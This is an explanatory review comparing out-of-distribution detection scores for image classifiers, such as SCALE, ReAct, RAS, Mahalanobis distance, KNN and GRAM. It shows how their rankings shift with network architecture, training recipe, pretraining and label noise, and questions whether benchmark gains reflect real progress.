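| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 85.44 | 90.42 |

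SCALE beats both energy and ASH-P in three of the four set-ups. The condition holds in only one set-up, so SCALE wins in at least two where the condition fails. Tuning may have found percentiles at which Γ was still positive, or a comparison of average shares may be too crude to predict how individual images rank.

ReAct is based on the observation that OOD images produce unusually large features. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's features by size and averaged them across images at each rank. The largest features had higher values for OOD images on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but lower values on the three ResNet-18 set-ups. Because the pattern was the same for three datasets that share an architecture, Guglielmo and Masana suspect that it depends more on the model than on the data. The comparison between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet supports this, since both use the same OOD images, but the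 two networks also differ in training and number of classes.

### RAS keeps the order of the features and replaces their values

Guglielmo and Masana propose a remedy, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), that works whether or not the features can be negative. RAS sorts the features of each ID image and averages the sorted lists into a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, without changing the features' positions. RAS then computes the energy score from the edited features.

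Suppose the profile is (5.5, 3.5, −2.5, −4) and the class weights are again (1, 1, −1, −1). RAS keeps only the order of the features, which is the same in inputs A and B, so both become (5.5, 3.5, −2.5, −4), with a logit of 15.5. A third input, (1, 6, −4, 2), becomes (−2.5, 5.5, −4, 3.5), and its logit falls from 9 to 3.5 because its second-largest feature has a negative weight.

The order contains nearly all the information the classifier needs. With RAS, ImageNet accuracy went from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50 and stayed at 81.14% on the ViT. RAS has no threshold to tune and needs no OOD images. A small held-out set of ID images is enough to build the profile.

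For each network, the table compares RAS with the best results among the other editing methods and unedited energy. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent. The best AUROC and the best FPR95 can come from different methods.

| ID dataset and network | RAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.24 / 40.16 | 90.00 / 48.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.09 / 52.31 | 81.52 / 54.29 |
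| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 89.51 / 36.70 | 90.51 / 38.15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.55 / 40.92 | 90.42 / 34.02 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 83.78 / 46.87 | 84.27 / 49.01 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 83.31 / 46.28 | 77.87 / 69.45 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 84.86 / 45.29 | 80.85 / 64.06 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 81.48 / 55.19 | 79.12 / 65.23 |

The paper says that RAS beats every compared method in every setting except the ImageNet ResNet-50, which is true by FPR95. By AUROC, RAS also loses to ASH-S on ImageNet-200 and to ReAct on EfficientNet-B0. On the ResNet-50, the usual test network for this family of methods, it trails SCALE, ASH-S, ASH-B and ReAct. Its advantage is that its performance doesn't drop sharply on any of the tested networks.

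Guglielmo and Masana chose the networks and the rival methods, as the inventors of a method usually do, but they also tuned the rivals on OOD images, an advantage RAS didn't have. A comparison in the appendix is less favourable to RAS. It includes AdaSCALE, a variant of SCALE that adjusts the percentile for each image according to how much its activations shift when the image changes slightly. One version had a better AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight settings, including 82.39% on the ViT, but reached only 77.76% on CIFAR-10. RAS had a lower FPR95 than both versions in six settings. AdaSCALE also needs an extra backward pass for each image.

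On the ImageNet ResNet-50, RAS helped by making both the ID and the OOD scores less spread out. The standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less, even though the gap between their average scores narrowed from 4.85 to 4.39. Guglielmo and Masana also tried shifting only the features above the profile downwards, which is similar to what ReAct does, or only those below it upwards. Each shift alone raised AUROC by about 2 points on ImageNet, and the full method raised it by 2.86. On CIFAR-10, however, the downward shift alone raised it by 1.53 points and the full method by only 0.20.

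### Distance-based scores do better on transformers

The main comparison with RAS covers only methods that edit the features. Guglielmo and Masana give results for many other scores in their appendix, and these change the comparison. The next table shows AUROC in percent on the same ImageNet test sets as before.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.55 | 81.03 | 82.48 |
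| Energy | 84.03 | 72.35 | 78.08 |
| GEN | 84.60 | 85.33 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.72 | 87.18 | 84.96 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.63 | 87.60 | 86.74 |
| KNN | 82.55 | 84.13 | 82.27 |
| ViM | 84.44 | 86.51 | 86.02 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 79.12 | 83.19 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 68.64 | 71.23 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 81.48 | 82.33 |

Mahalanobis distance ranks last on the ResNet-50 and second on the ViT, while SCALE falls from first to last. Of the 45 pairs of scores, 32 change order between these two networks. Only 9 change between the ViT and Swin-T, and some of those pairs differ by a few tenths of a point. RAS is only slightly better than MSP on the ViT and slightly worse on Swin-T, at least by AUROC. GEN is the only score that stays above 84.5% on all three networks.

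Other tests gave similar results. Krumpl and colleagues compared scores on four ViT-B/16 models, each trained with a different method. KNN, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM continued to perform comparatively well, while methods that reshape the activations got much worse. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have unintentionally tuned many scores to ResNet features. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that ViM and distance-based scores are among the best for far-OOD images on a ViT and a Swin transformer. Many standard scores did noticeably worse on near-OOD images, where the paper's own method came first.

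### Rank tests on a VGG-13 and a ViT

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used statistical tests to identify differences between scores that were larger than expected by chance. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions.

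Their measures, AURC and AUGRC, come from research on when a classifier should decline to answer. Both start by accepting the inputs with the highest scores and then gradually accept more. AURC averages the share of accepted inputs that are failures. AUGRC averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures. In the OOD tests, the failures are the OOD images, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave out misclassified ID images. If π is the share of OOD images in the test set, then

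AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

For a fixed network and test set, π is the same for every score, so AUGRC and AUROC rank the scores identically, but AURC can rank them differently.

The statistical procedure first ranks all the scores within each block, which is a combination of datasets, training method and measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the scores' average ranks over the blocks differ by more than chance would allow. If they do, pairwise tests identify which scores differ, with a correction for the large number of pairs. The result is one or more groups of statistically tied scores rather than a single best score.

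A small worked example ranked six scores over 15 blocks by how well they detected misclassified CIFAR-10 images. GEN had an average rank of 1.7, a learned confidence score 2.2, MSP 3.1 and energy 5.5. The learned score was tied with both GEN and MSP, but GEN was significantly better than MSP. Because two scores can each be tied with a third without being tied with each other, the procedure looks for groups in which every pair is tied.

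The tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The 15 blocks are five repetitions of three training methods, not 15 independent datasets. The main analysis also counts the same scores on the same images twice, once under AURC and once under AUGRC.

On the VGG-13, energy, MaxLogit and NNGuide were regularly in the top group for near-OOD images. As the OOD images became more distant and the classes more numerous, fDBD and CTM took over, where CTM is the highest cosine similarity between the features and any class's weight vector. NNGuide also stayed near the top in many settings. On the ViT, the most consistent scores at all three distances were GradNorm and the reconstruction error of kernel PCA. The latter fits a curved surface to the unit-length ID features and measures how far a new image lies from it. GradNorm measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if training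 pushed the probabilities towards being equal. Up to a constant, it is

S(x) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (Σₖ |1 − K·pₖ|)

for K classes, so it is high when the features are large and the probabilities uneven.

ViM was often in the top group on the ViT for near and far images, but not for those in between. GEN and MSP were among the best on both networks at a different task, detecting ordinary misclassifications.

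GradNorm led on the ViT that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested, but on ImageNet, Guglielmo and Masana found it worse than guessing on two transformers. Its AUROC was 40.76% on ViT-B/16 and 40.32% on Swin-T, compared with 83.34% on the ResNet-50. Part of the difference between the studies may come from a filter that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied, which projects the features onto the directions in which ID images vary most. They report that GradNorm worked much better on the ViT with this filter than without it. The datasets and the ViTs' training also differed.

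### An explanation from the geometry of the features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the rankings through neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of a classifier. Each class's features cluster tightly around their mean, the class means settle at equal angles from one another, and each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its mean. The next table gives two of their measures of collapse for each network, both of which are zero when collapse is perfect. "Spread" compares the variation within classes with the variation between them, and "misalignment" compares the weight vectors with the class means.

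| ID dataset | VGG-13 spread | ViT spread | VGG-13 misalignment | ViT misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 | 0.0120 | 0.032 | 1.269 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 | 0.0124 | 0.128 | 0.854 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.0372 | 0.032 | 1.129 |

Under full collapse, an ID image's features point almost exactly along one weight vector, so its CTM score is close to 1. An OOD image whose features fall between the class directions gets a lower score. This is consistent with the results for the VGG-13 trained on TinyImageNet, where CTM did especially well. On CIFAR-100 the weights and class means are less closely aligned, and fDBD, which uses the decision boundaries, is also among the best scores. In the ViT the weights and means are poorly aligned, so similarity to a class direction is a poor guide. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that kernel PCA does better there because it makes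 no assumption about where the class means lie.

The account is plausible, but it was proposed after the rankings were known and rests on only eight combinations of network and dataset. It also assumes that OOD features fall between the class directions, which the collapse of ID features doesn't guarantee. And misalignment on the VGG-13 is the same for CIFAR-10 as for TinyImageNet, although energy and MaxLogit lead on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and CTM does best on TinyImageNet, so the account has to explain that difference with other measures of collapse. A stronger test would vary the degree of collapse in one architecture and check whether the ranking changed with it.

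### Pretraining changes along with the architecture

The VGG-13 was trained only on its ID dataset, whereas the ViT was first pretrained on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute much of the ViT's weaker collapse to structure left over from pretraining. They didn't check thoroughly whether the ViT had already seen the OOD categories. Some overlap is very likely, because TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets for the CIFAR networks, takes its classes from ImageNet. Separating the effect of architecture from that of pretraining would require a ViT trained from scratch and a pretrained VGG-13, and the experiments include neither.

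The ImageNet comparisons have a milder form of the same problem, since each ready-made network comes with its own training recipe. Guglielmo and Masana used two ResNet-50s, and the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance was 71.93% on one and 49.5% on the other, even though the architecture was the same. The lack of a ReLU is an architectural property that gives a clear reason why SCALE's ratio can lose its meaning. The rise of Mahalanobis distance in the ranking on transformers has no such explanation, and training could account for part of it.

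## Does the ranking hold when only the training recipe changes?

A training recipe is the combination of augmentations, loss, regularisation and schedule used to train a network. To isolate its effect, researchers must keep the architecture and training images the same.

Torchvision, a widely used software library, makes this comparison easy because it offers some of its ImageNet networks trained with both an older and a newer recipe. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared four scores on its two ResNet-50s. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

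| Score | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | 86.68 / 44.81 | 65.77 / 72.07 |
| ASH | 83.97 / 49.62 | 53.53 / 90.59 |
| MaxLogit | 83.02 / 53.02 | 72.84 / 84.75 |
| KNN | 80.64 / 52.50 | 79.91 / 55.09 |

Five of the six pairs of scores change order by AUROC under the newer recipe. KNN goes from last to first because its AUROC stays about the same while the others fall, with ASH dropping almost to chance. Yet the newer recipe makes a better classifier, raising ImageNet accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92%.

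### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

Krumpl and colleagues carried out a much larger test of the same kind, published in January 2026. They ran 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet and none of them designed for OOD detection. One network had the original recipe, with an accuracy of 76.19%. The others fall into five groups:

- 22 used special augmentations, such as blending images or changing their style.
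- 15 came from adversarial training, which uses images with small pixel changes meant to fool the network.
- 10 used modern recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy.
- 7 learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised training before getting a classification layer.
- 1 kept its spatial filters at random values.

The eight OOD sets fall into four categories. The near-OOD and far-OOD categories contain the usual OpenOOD sets for ImageNet. "Extreme" OOD consists of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes. The fourth category consists of the synthetic images that Bitterwolf and colleagues made as unit tests.

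Krumpl and colleagues retuned the scores for every network on held-out ID and OOD images. SCALE and ASH, for example, could use any of seven percentiles from 65 to 95. The default settings come from work on the original recipe, so a score might fail on a new network only because its percentile no longer suits that network. Retuning largely rules out this explanation. It also gives scores with settings to tune an advantage over those without any, such as MSP and GRAM. That advantage may not carry over to real use, where there may be no OOD images to tune on.

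### How much depends on the combination of network and score

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to find out what drives the differences in AUROC. This technique splits the total variation in the results into shares for each factor and for combinations of factors.

As a small example, the four AUROCs for ASH and KNN on the two torchvision networks average 74.51%. KNN averages 11.5 points more than ASH, and the older recipe averages 15.6 points more than the newer one. If these two effects were additive, ASH would have an AUROC of 76.5% with the older recipe. It actually has 83.97%, and the other three results also differ from their predicted values by 7.4 points. This difference is the interaction, the part of the result that depends on the specific combination of score and network. Measured by sums of squares, the choice of score accounts for 22% of the variation, the recipe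 for 41% and the interaction for 37%.

The full study gives these shares.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Interaction of network and score | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Score | 7.08 |
| Interaction of score and OOD category | 5.30 |
| Interaction of network and OOD category | 3.39 |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66 |
| Remainder | 10.62 |

The kind of OOD image has the largest effect, mainly because near-OOD images are hard for every score. The interaction between network and score has the second-largest effect, larger than the separate effects of network and score combined.

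The interaction between 56 networks and 21 scores has 1,100 degrees of freedom, so it could absorb a lot of random variation, but judging by the size of the remainder, chance alone would give it only about 2.5% of the total. Chance alone would give the interaction of all three factors about 7.5%, so its 8.66% is weak support for the paper's view that this interaction is systematic.

Without the near-OOD sets, the network-score interaction's share of the variation rises from 21.05% to 33.4%. Most of this rise is arithmetic, because removing near-OOD images removes most of the variation between categories, and 21.05% of the original total is already 32% of the variation left after excluding the category effect. Krumpl and colleagues interpret the rise differently, as a sign that the hardest images had partly hidden the interaction. Leaving out any one of the other three categories gives shares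 between 16.5% and 22.5%, so the interaction doesn't come from any single kind of image.

An interaction can occur without any change in rank, for example when one score's lead over another shrinks from ten points to two. The Friedman test that Krumpl and colleagues ran on the rankings is a better guide to whether the order holds. Its result, χ² = 467.97, implies that the rankings of the 21 scores on any two of these networks have an average correlation of about 0.41, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So the ranking on one network helps predict the ranking on another, but not very well.

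### SCALE has the best average rank but varies widely

SCALE has the best mean rank across the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.08 to 6.22. Its success therefore extends beyond the usual test network.

The paper is inconsistent about which score comes second. It first lists NNGuide, ASH and fDBD after SCALE, but then ranks GRAM second, with a mean of 6.54 and an interval from 5.84 to 7.24, which overlaps slightly with SCALE's. Either way, GRAM, a 2020 method that checks feature statistics throughout the network, is near the top, and MSP is in the lower part of the table.

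The widths of the intervals also imply that SCALE's rank varies more from one network to another than GRAM's, with a standard deviation of about 4 places compared with about 2.6. Because SCALE's mean rank is only 5.15, a spread that large means it is often at or near the top but sometimes well down the list.

SCALE, ASH and ReAct all perform best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues call this over-specialisation, since researchers probably developed and tested these methods on networks of that kind. This result alone doesn't prove over-specialisation, because most scores do well on the original network. Its average AUROC over all 21 scores is 89.07%, the third highest of the 56 networks. The stronger evidence is that some scores lose much less than others when the recipe changes. Averaged over all networks and scores, AUROC is about 4 points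 lower than on the original network. GRAM loses only 1.74 points, and fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries, loses 2.17.

These mean ranks depend on which recipes and images went into them. More than a quarter of the networks come from adversarial training, which few people use for ordinary classifiers. Two entries, one for style augmentation and one for training on stylised images, have the same accuracy and calibration error and almost the same AUROC, so they may be one network counted twice.

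The choice of test images probably raises GRAM's rank. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the synthetic images make up two of the four categories, and AUROCs often vary most between recipes in those two. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that a network's earlier layers are better at recognising such simple images, and GRAM uses those layers. GRAM did poorly on near-OOD images in its original tests, so it may not rank as high when the main task is to detect unfamiliar animals among familiar ones.

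The study also has only one network for most recipes, so it can't fully separate the effects of those recipes from variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain the large changes, because when Zhang and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, AUROCs had a standard deviation of less than one point. A more serious limit is that all 56 networks share one architecture. The study also tested four ViTs and found a similar pattern, but four are too few to estimate the size of the interaction in ViTs.

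### What MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing do to the logits

Three techniques in modern recipes change the labels the network learns from. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, so a picture might count as 70% dog and 30% car. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label in proportion to area. Label smoothing takes a small part of the target probability, usually 10%, from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes.

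Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at networks trained with MixUp, with CutMix, and with torchvision's newer recipe, which uses all three techniques. The OOD images were plant photographs from iNaturalist. The last column gives the average feature vector length for ImageNet test images, scaled so that the value for the newer torchvision recipe is 1.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | FPR95, MaxLogit (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) | Feature length |
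|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 | 2.91 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 | 2.22 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 | 1.40 |
| Newer torchvision | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 | 1.00 |

ReAct and MaxLogit both get worse as accuracy rises. ReAct leads by at least 12 points on the first three networks but trails by 11 on the last.

Label smoothing shows why the logits become less useful for detection. With ordinary labels, the loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, so training keeps increasing that lead. With 1,000 classes and 10% smoothing, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the rest. The loss is lowest when the correct logit leads the others by log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and a bigger lead raises the loss. MixUp and CutMix also discourage large leads, because they divide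 the target between two classes.

Lowering every image's largest logit by the same proportion wouldn't harm detection with MaxLogit, because the images would keep their ranking. But Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and MixUp lower the largest logits of ID images proportionally more than those of OOD images. Suppose an ID image has a largest logit of 20 and an OOD image has 15. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 15%, they end up at 12 and 12.75, and the OOD image scores higher.

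To test each part of the newer recipe separately, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200 with one change at a time. Label smoothing and MixUp, which both alter the training labels, clearly lowered the AUROC of MaxLogit. Two augmentations that leave the labels unchanged had little effect, as did longer training, a different weight decay and averaging the weights over time. Modern recipes therefore seem to harm these scores mainly by changing the labels.

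Changing one ingredient of the training recipe can reverse a ranking. With the older recipe, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 87.00% on these ImageNet-200 networks and KNN had 86.54%. Adding MixUp alone lowered MaxLogit to 84.00%, while none of the recipe changes changed KNN's AUROC by more than about one point.

How a recipe uses blended images also matters. RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on unblended images and adds the MixUp loss to it. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 86.97% with RegMixup. In the larger study, the RegMixup network averaged 88.14% over the 21 scores, compared with 84.13% for MixUp.

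### Is the damage in the features or in the last layer?

Krumpl and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the features. ReAct relies on average activations being even for ID images and uneven for OOD images. This contrast changes progressively under MixUp, CutMix and the newer torchvision recipe. With the newer recipe, the features vary less overall, and the share of activations close to zero is about a hundred times as high as with the original recipe.

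They describe the features as increasingly compressed, but one of their measures, the participation ratio, only partly supports this. It estimates how many directions the features effectively use. MixUp and CutMix lower it, but the newer torchvision recipe roughly doubles it compared with the original. That network's features are smaller and sparser, yet spread over more directions.

An experiment by Xiong and colleagues suggests that the last layer accounts for more of the drop in AUROC. They froze the features of the newer torchvision ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer, without label smoothing or MixUp. The AUROC of MaxLogit rose from 72.84% to 83.08%, about the same as with the older recipe. ASH rose from 53.53% to 81.70%, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 80.31%. Retraining the last layer therefore recovered most of the AUROC that both scores had lost.

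Not every score recovered fully. NNGuide, which compares features as well as using logits, rose from 65.77% to 77.54%, still 9 points below its result with the older recipe. KNN stayed at 79.91% because it doesn't use the last layer. From highest to lowest AUROC, the order was then MaxLogit, ASH, KNN, NNGuide, which neither original network gave. KNN still had the best FPR95 of the four.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect OOD images better?

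Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar classes, which suggests that a user could improve detection just by training a more accurate classifier. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC tends to rise with accuracy among networks with accuracies up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, AUROC tends to decline slightly as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.08.

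The second correlation is close to zero partly because it pools all the scores and kinds of OOD image, which adds a lot of other variation. The pattern is clearer in each network's average AUROC over the 21 scores. Only two of the 26 networks more accurate than the original have a higher average than it does. The most accurate network, trained with the newer torchvision recipe, has an average of 74.33%, the second-lowest of the 56.

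Accuracy itself may not cause either trend. The rise comes mainly from adversarial training, where stronger pixel changes lower both accuracy and AUROC. Within the other trend, networks with almost the same accuracy can differ by more than 10 points in average AUROC, as these six do. All values are percentages.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
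| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| A3, a modern combined recipe | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37 | 79.02 |

AugMix, AutoAugment and PixMix change the images but not the labels, and they do little or no harm. The table fits the finding that changing the labels causes much of the harm, though the contrastive network shows that this can't be the only cause.

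The trends also differ between scores. As accuracy rises to its original level, detection improves steeply with MSP and GEN and modestly with KNN and fDBD. Above that level, detection drops sharply with SCALE and ReAct, hardly at all with GEN and GRAM, and not at all with KL matching. Training a more accurate network can therefore change which score is best.

### Telling OOD images from the classifier's own mistakes

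A score might look like a good OOD detector because it detects any uncertainty, including on ID images that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by computing AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. The table shows the results for three scores, in percent.

| Comparison | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID against OOD | 90.72 | 89.13 | 89.67 |
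| Misclassified ID against OOD | 67.70 | 83.96 | 89.66 |
| Correctly classified against misclassified ID | 84.75 | 63.15 | 50.03 |

MSP is the best of the three when the classifier is right and by far the worst when the classifier is wrong. GRAM does equally well in both cases, but its scores don't distinguish correct predictions from mistakes. GRAM is therefore the better choice for detecting new classes but useless for detecting errors on familiar ones.

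This split explains part of the link with accuracy. If a is the share of ID images that the network classifies correctly, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified)

If MSP's AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified ID images stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would add 16% of the 23-point difference between them, or about 3.7 points, to its overall AUROC. KNN would gain 0.8 points and GRAM nothing. Some of MSP's rise therefore comes from having fewer mistakes in the ID test set. Fewer mistakes don't explain all of it, because the two AUROCs also rise and then fall as accuracy increases.

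MixUp and CutMix are again exceptions. On networks trained with them, every score does about equally well on correctly and wrongly classified images. Even without its usual drop in performance on the wrongly classified ones, MSP can have a poor overall AUROC.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning a vision transformer

There was already evidence for such effects in transformers. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 ViTs that classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some were trained only on ImageNet, some were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and others started from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

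The best score depended on the pretraining. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on NINCO, the hand-checked set of near-OOD photographs, with FPR95s below 30% for the best networks. MaxLogit's FPR95 was roughly 45% to 60% with most of the same networks. With CLIP pretraining, MaxLogit was the best score, and feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance often had an FPR95 above 90%. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training, which is based on cosine similarity, arranges the features in a way that doesn't suit feature-based scores.

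A much smaller change, to the learning rate in fine-tuning, could also reverse a ranking. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Müller and Hein report detailed results for 27 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, each fine-tuned on ImageNet once with a rate of 0.01 and once with 0.03. The results for one of these networks follow.

| | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
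| Accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| FPR95 on NINCO, MaxLogit (%) | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| FPR95 on NINCO, Mahalanobis (%) | 31.9 | 34.1 |
| FPR95 on synthetic images, MaxLogit (%) | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FPR95 on synthetic images, Mahalanobis (%) | 0.0 | 48.1 |

Changing the learning rate hardly affects the results on NINCO, but on the synthetic images, Mahalanobis distance goes from perfect detection to accepting nearly half of the images as in-distribution. This failure is not visible in the accuracy or the NINCO result.

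The pattern holds across most of the 27 networks. At the higher learning rate, Mahalanobis distance failed at least six of the 17 synthetic unit tests on every network. At the lower rate, it passed all 17 on 18 networks. Weight decay in pretraining also mattered. With the larger of two weight decays and the lower learning rate, Mahalanobis distance passed every test on 13 of 14 networks and failed one test on the other. Müller and Hein conjecture that stronger weight decay gives the features a helpful structure and that a low learning rate preserves it.

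In the same results, Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than MaxLogit on NINCO in all 54 cases, whatever the augmentation, weight decay or learning rate. A ranking can therefore hold across many changes of recipe within one architecture and one kind of pretraining, at least for this pair of scores and this set of photographs.

### Training on wrong labels

Real training sets also contain mislabelled images. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) studied how this affects 20 post-hoc scores. It used 396 classifiers trained on 22 versions of four labelled image sets, some with clean labels and some with errors. Some errors came from human annotators or web pages, and others were generated artificially at the same rates. Each result is the median AUROC over seven OOD datasets.

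The table below compares five scores on CIFAR-100. All three columns use the same images, but in the last two about 40% of the training labels are wrong. "Random errors" are spread evenly, regardless of class or image.

| Score | Clean labels | Human errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 83.76 | 73.57 | 67.55 |
| KNN | 83.29 | 75.67 | 71.35 |
| GRAM | 82.93 | 76.31 | 82.64 |
| Energy | 81.41 | 73.65 | 67.42 |
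| Mahalanobis | 80.10 | 74.96 | 73.49 |

ReAct is the best of the five scores with clean labels and the worst with human labeling errors, though with human errors only 2.7 points separate it from GRAM. With random errors the gap grows to 15 points, because GRAM hardly changes. Random errors are easier to simulate than human ones, but results with them can be a misleading guide to how a score performs with real annotation mistakes.

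Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that most scores are poor at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images. This is especially a problem with noisy labels, which make the classifier wrong more often. Their study is less controlled than the one with 56 ResNet-50s because it includes convolutional networks, transformers and a third design without convolution or attention. But in both studies, GRAM holds up well when training departs from the usual recipe, and ReAct's lead can disappear.

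## Do successive methods add up to steady progress?

If the ranking of the scores changes with the dataset, architecture and training recipe, it is unclear what a new best result shows. Researchers still describe the field as advancing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the standard benchmark, that they were "gratified that the field has progressed significantly over the past few years". Even Krumpl and colleagues, who found such different rankings across 56 networks, begin from "steady advances in OOD detectors".

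Progress here can mean that the best score on a fixed test rises, that a new method outperforms older ones nearly everywhere, including on new networks and images, or that researchers come to understand when a method works and why it fails. The results table in a new paper is direct evidence only of a higher best score, but readers easily take it to mean that the method is better in general.

### Counting the steps

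The OpenOOD v1.5 results allow a simple test of whether each new method is generally better than the one before it. Energy dates from 2020, ReAct from 2021, and the other three from 2022, with ViM and KNN a few weeks apart in spring and ASH in September. The benchmark has eight columns, for near-OOD and far-OOD images on four ID datasets. The count below covers seven of them, giving 28 comparisons. It leaves out near-OOD images on CIFAR-100 because the earlier table doesn't give all five scores for them.

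| Step | AUROC rises in | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to ReAct | 4 of 7 columns | 4.20, ImageNet far | 0.79, CIFAR-10 far |
| ReAct to ViM | 3 of 7 | 3.06, CIFAR-10 far | 5.30, ImageNet near |
| ViM to KNN | 4 of 7 | 2.89, ImageNet-200 near | 2.50, ImageNet far |
| KNN to ASH | 4 of 7 | 7.07, ImageNet near | 15.37, CIFAR-10 near |

AUROC rises in 15 of the 28 comparisons, close to the half expected by chance. The count is still 15 if KNN is placed before ViM. ASH, the newest of the five methods, averages 83.5% over the seven columns, below energy's 85.3%, because it does so badly on CIFAR-10.

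Authors usually claim that their new method beats all the earlier ones, and it does in 13 of the 28 comparisons. We would expect about nine if a method's rank were unrelated to its date, so there is some upward trend, but the columns share many images and aren't independent tests.

The best available score has risen in most columns, but no method in this list replaces its predecessor. In six of the seven columns, the best of the four newer methods beats both MSP and energy, by 2.15 to 6.27 points. That best method is KNN in two of those columns, ViM in one and ASH in three. In the seventh column, near-OOD images on ImageNet-200, none of the newer methods beats MSP or energy.

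### How a gain can arise without a better method

Tuning a method on the OOD test data can make it look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues list training or tuning on this data among the field's common errors. Suppose a method has seven equally good settings, and chance moves the measured AUROC of each by a standard deviation of one point, independently of the others. The best of the seven will look about 1.35 points better, on average, than an equally good rival with nothing to tune. This effect is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring settings tend to give similar results. A more serious problem is that the chosen setting may actually suit the OOD images in the test, while a user will meet different ones.

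OpenOOD v1.5 therefore sets aside OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't occur in the test. It uses 1,000 TinyImageNet images in 20 classes for the CIFAR datasets and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. This is an improvement, but both collections also supply test images, so methods are still tuned on images similar to those they are tested on.

Authors can also choose which measure to emphasize. The energy paper's abstract reports the 18-point drop in FPR95, while average AUROC in the same experiment rose by less than one point.

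The choice of test sets matters just as much. Yang and colleagues complain that some papers report results only on datasets where their method does well. They add that some older tests are so easy that results exceed 99%, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% means little. Of the six scores in the OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, MSP, KNN, ViM and ASH each come first in at least one column, so a paper could truthfully report any of the four as the winner, depending on which column it used.

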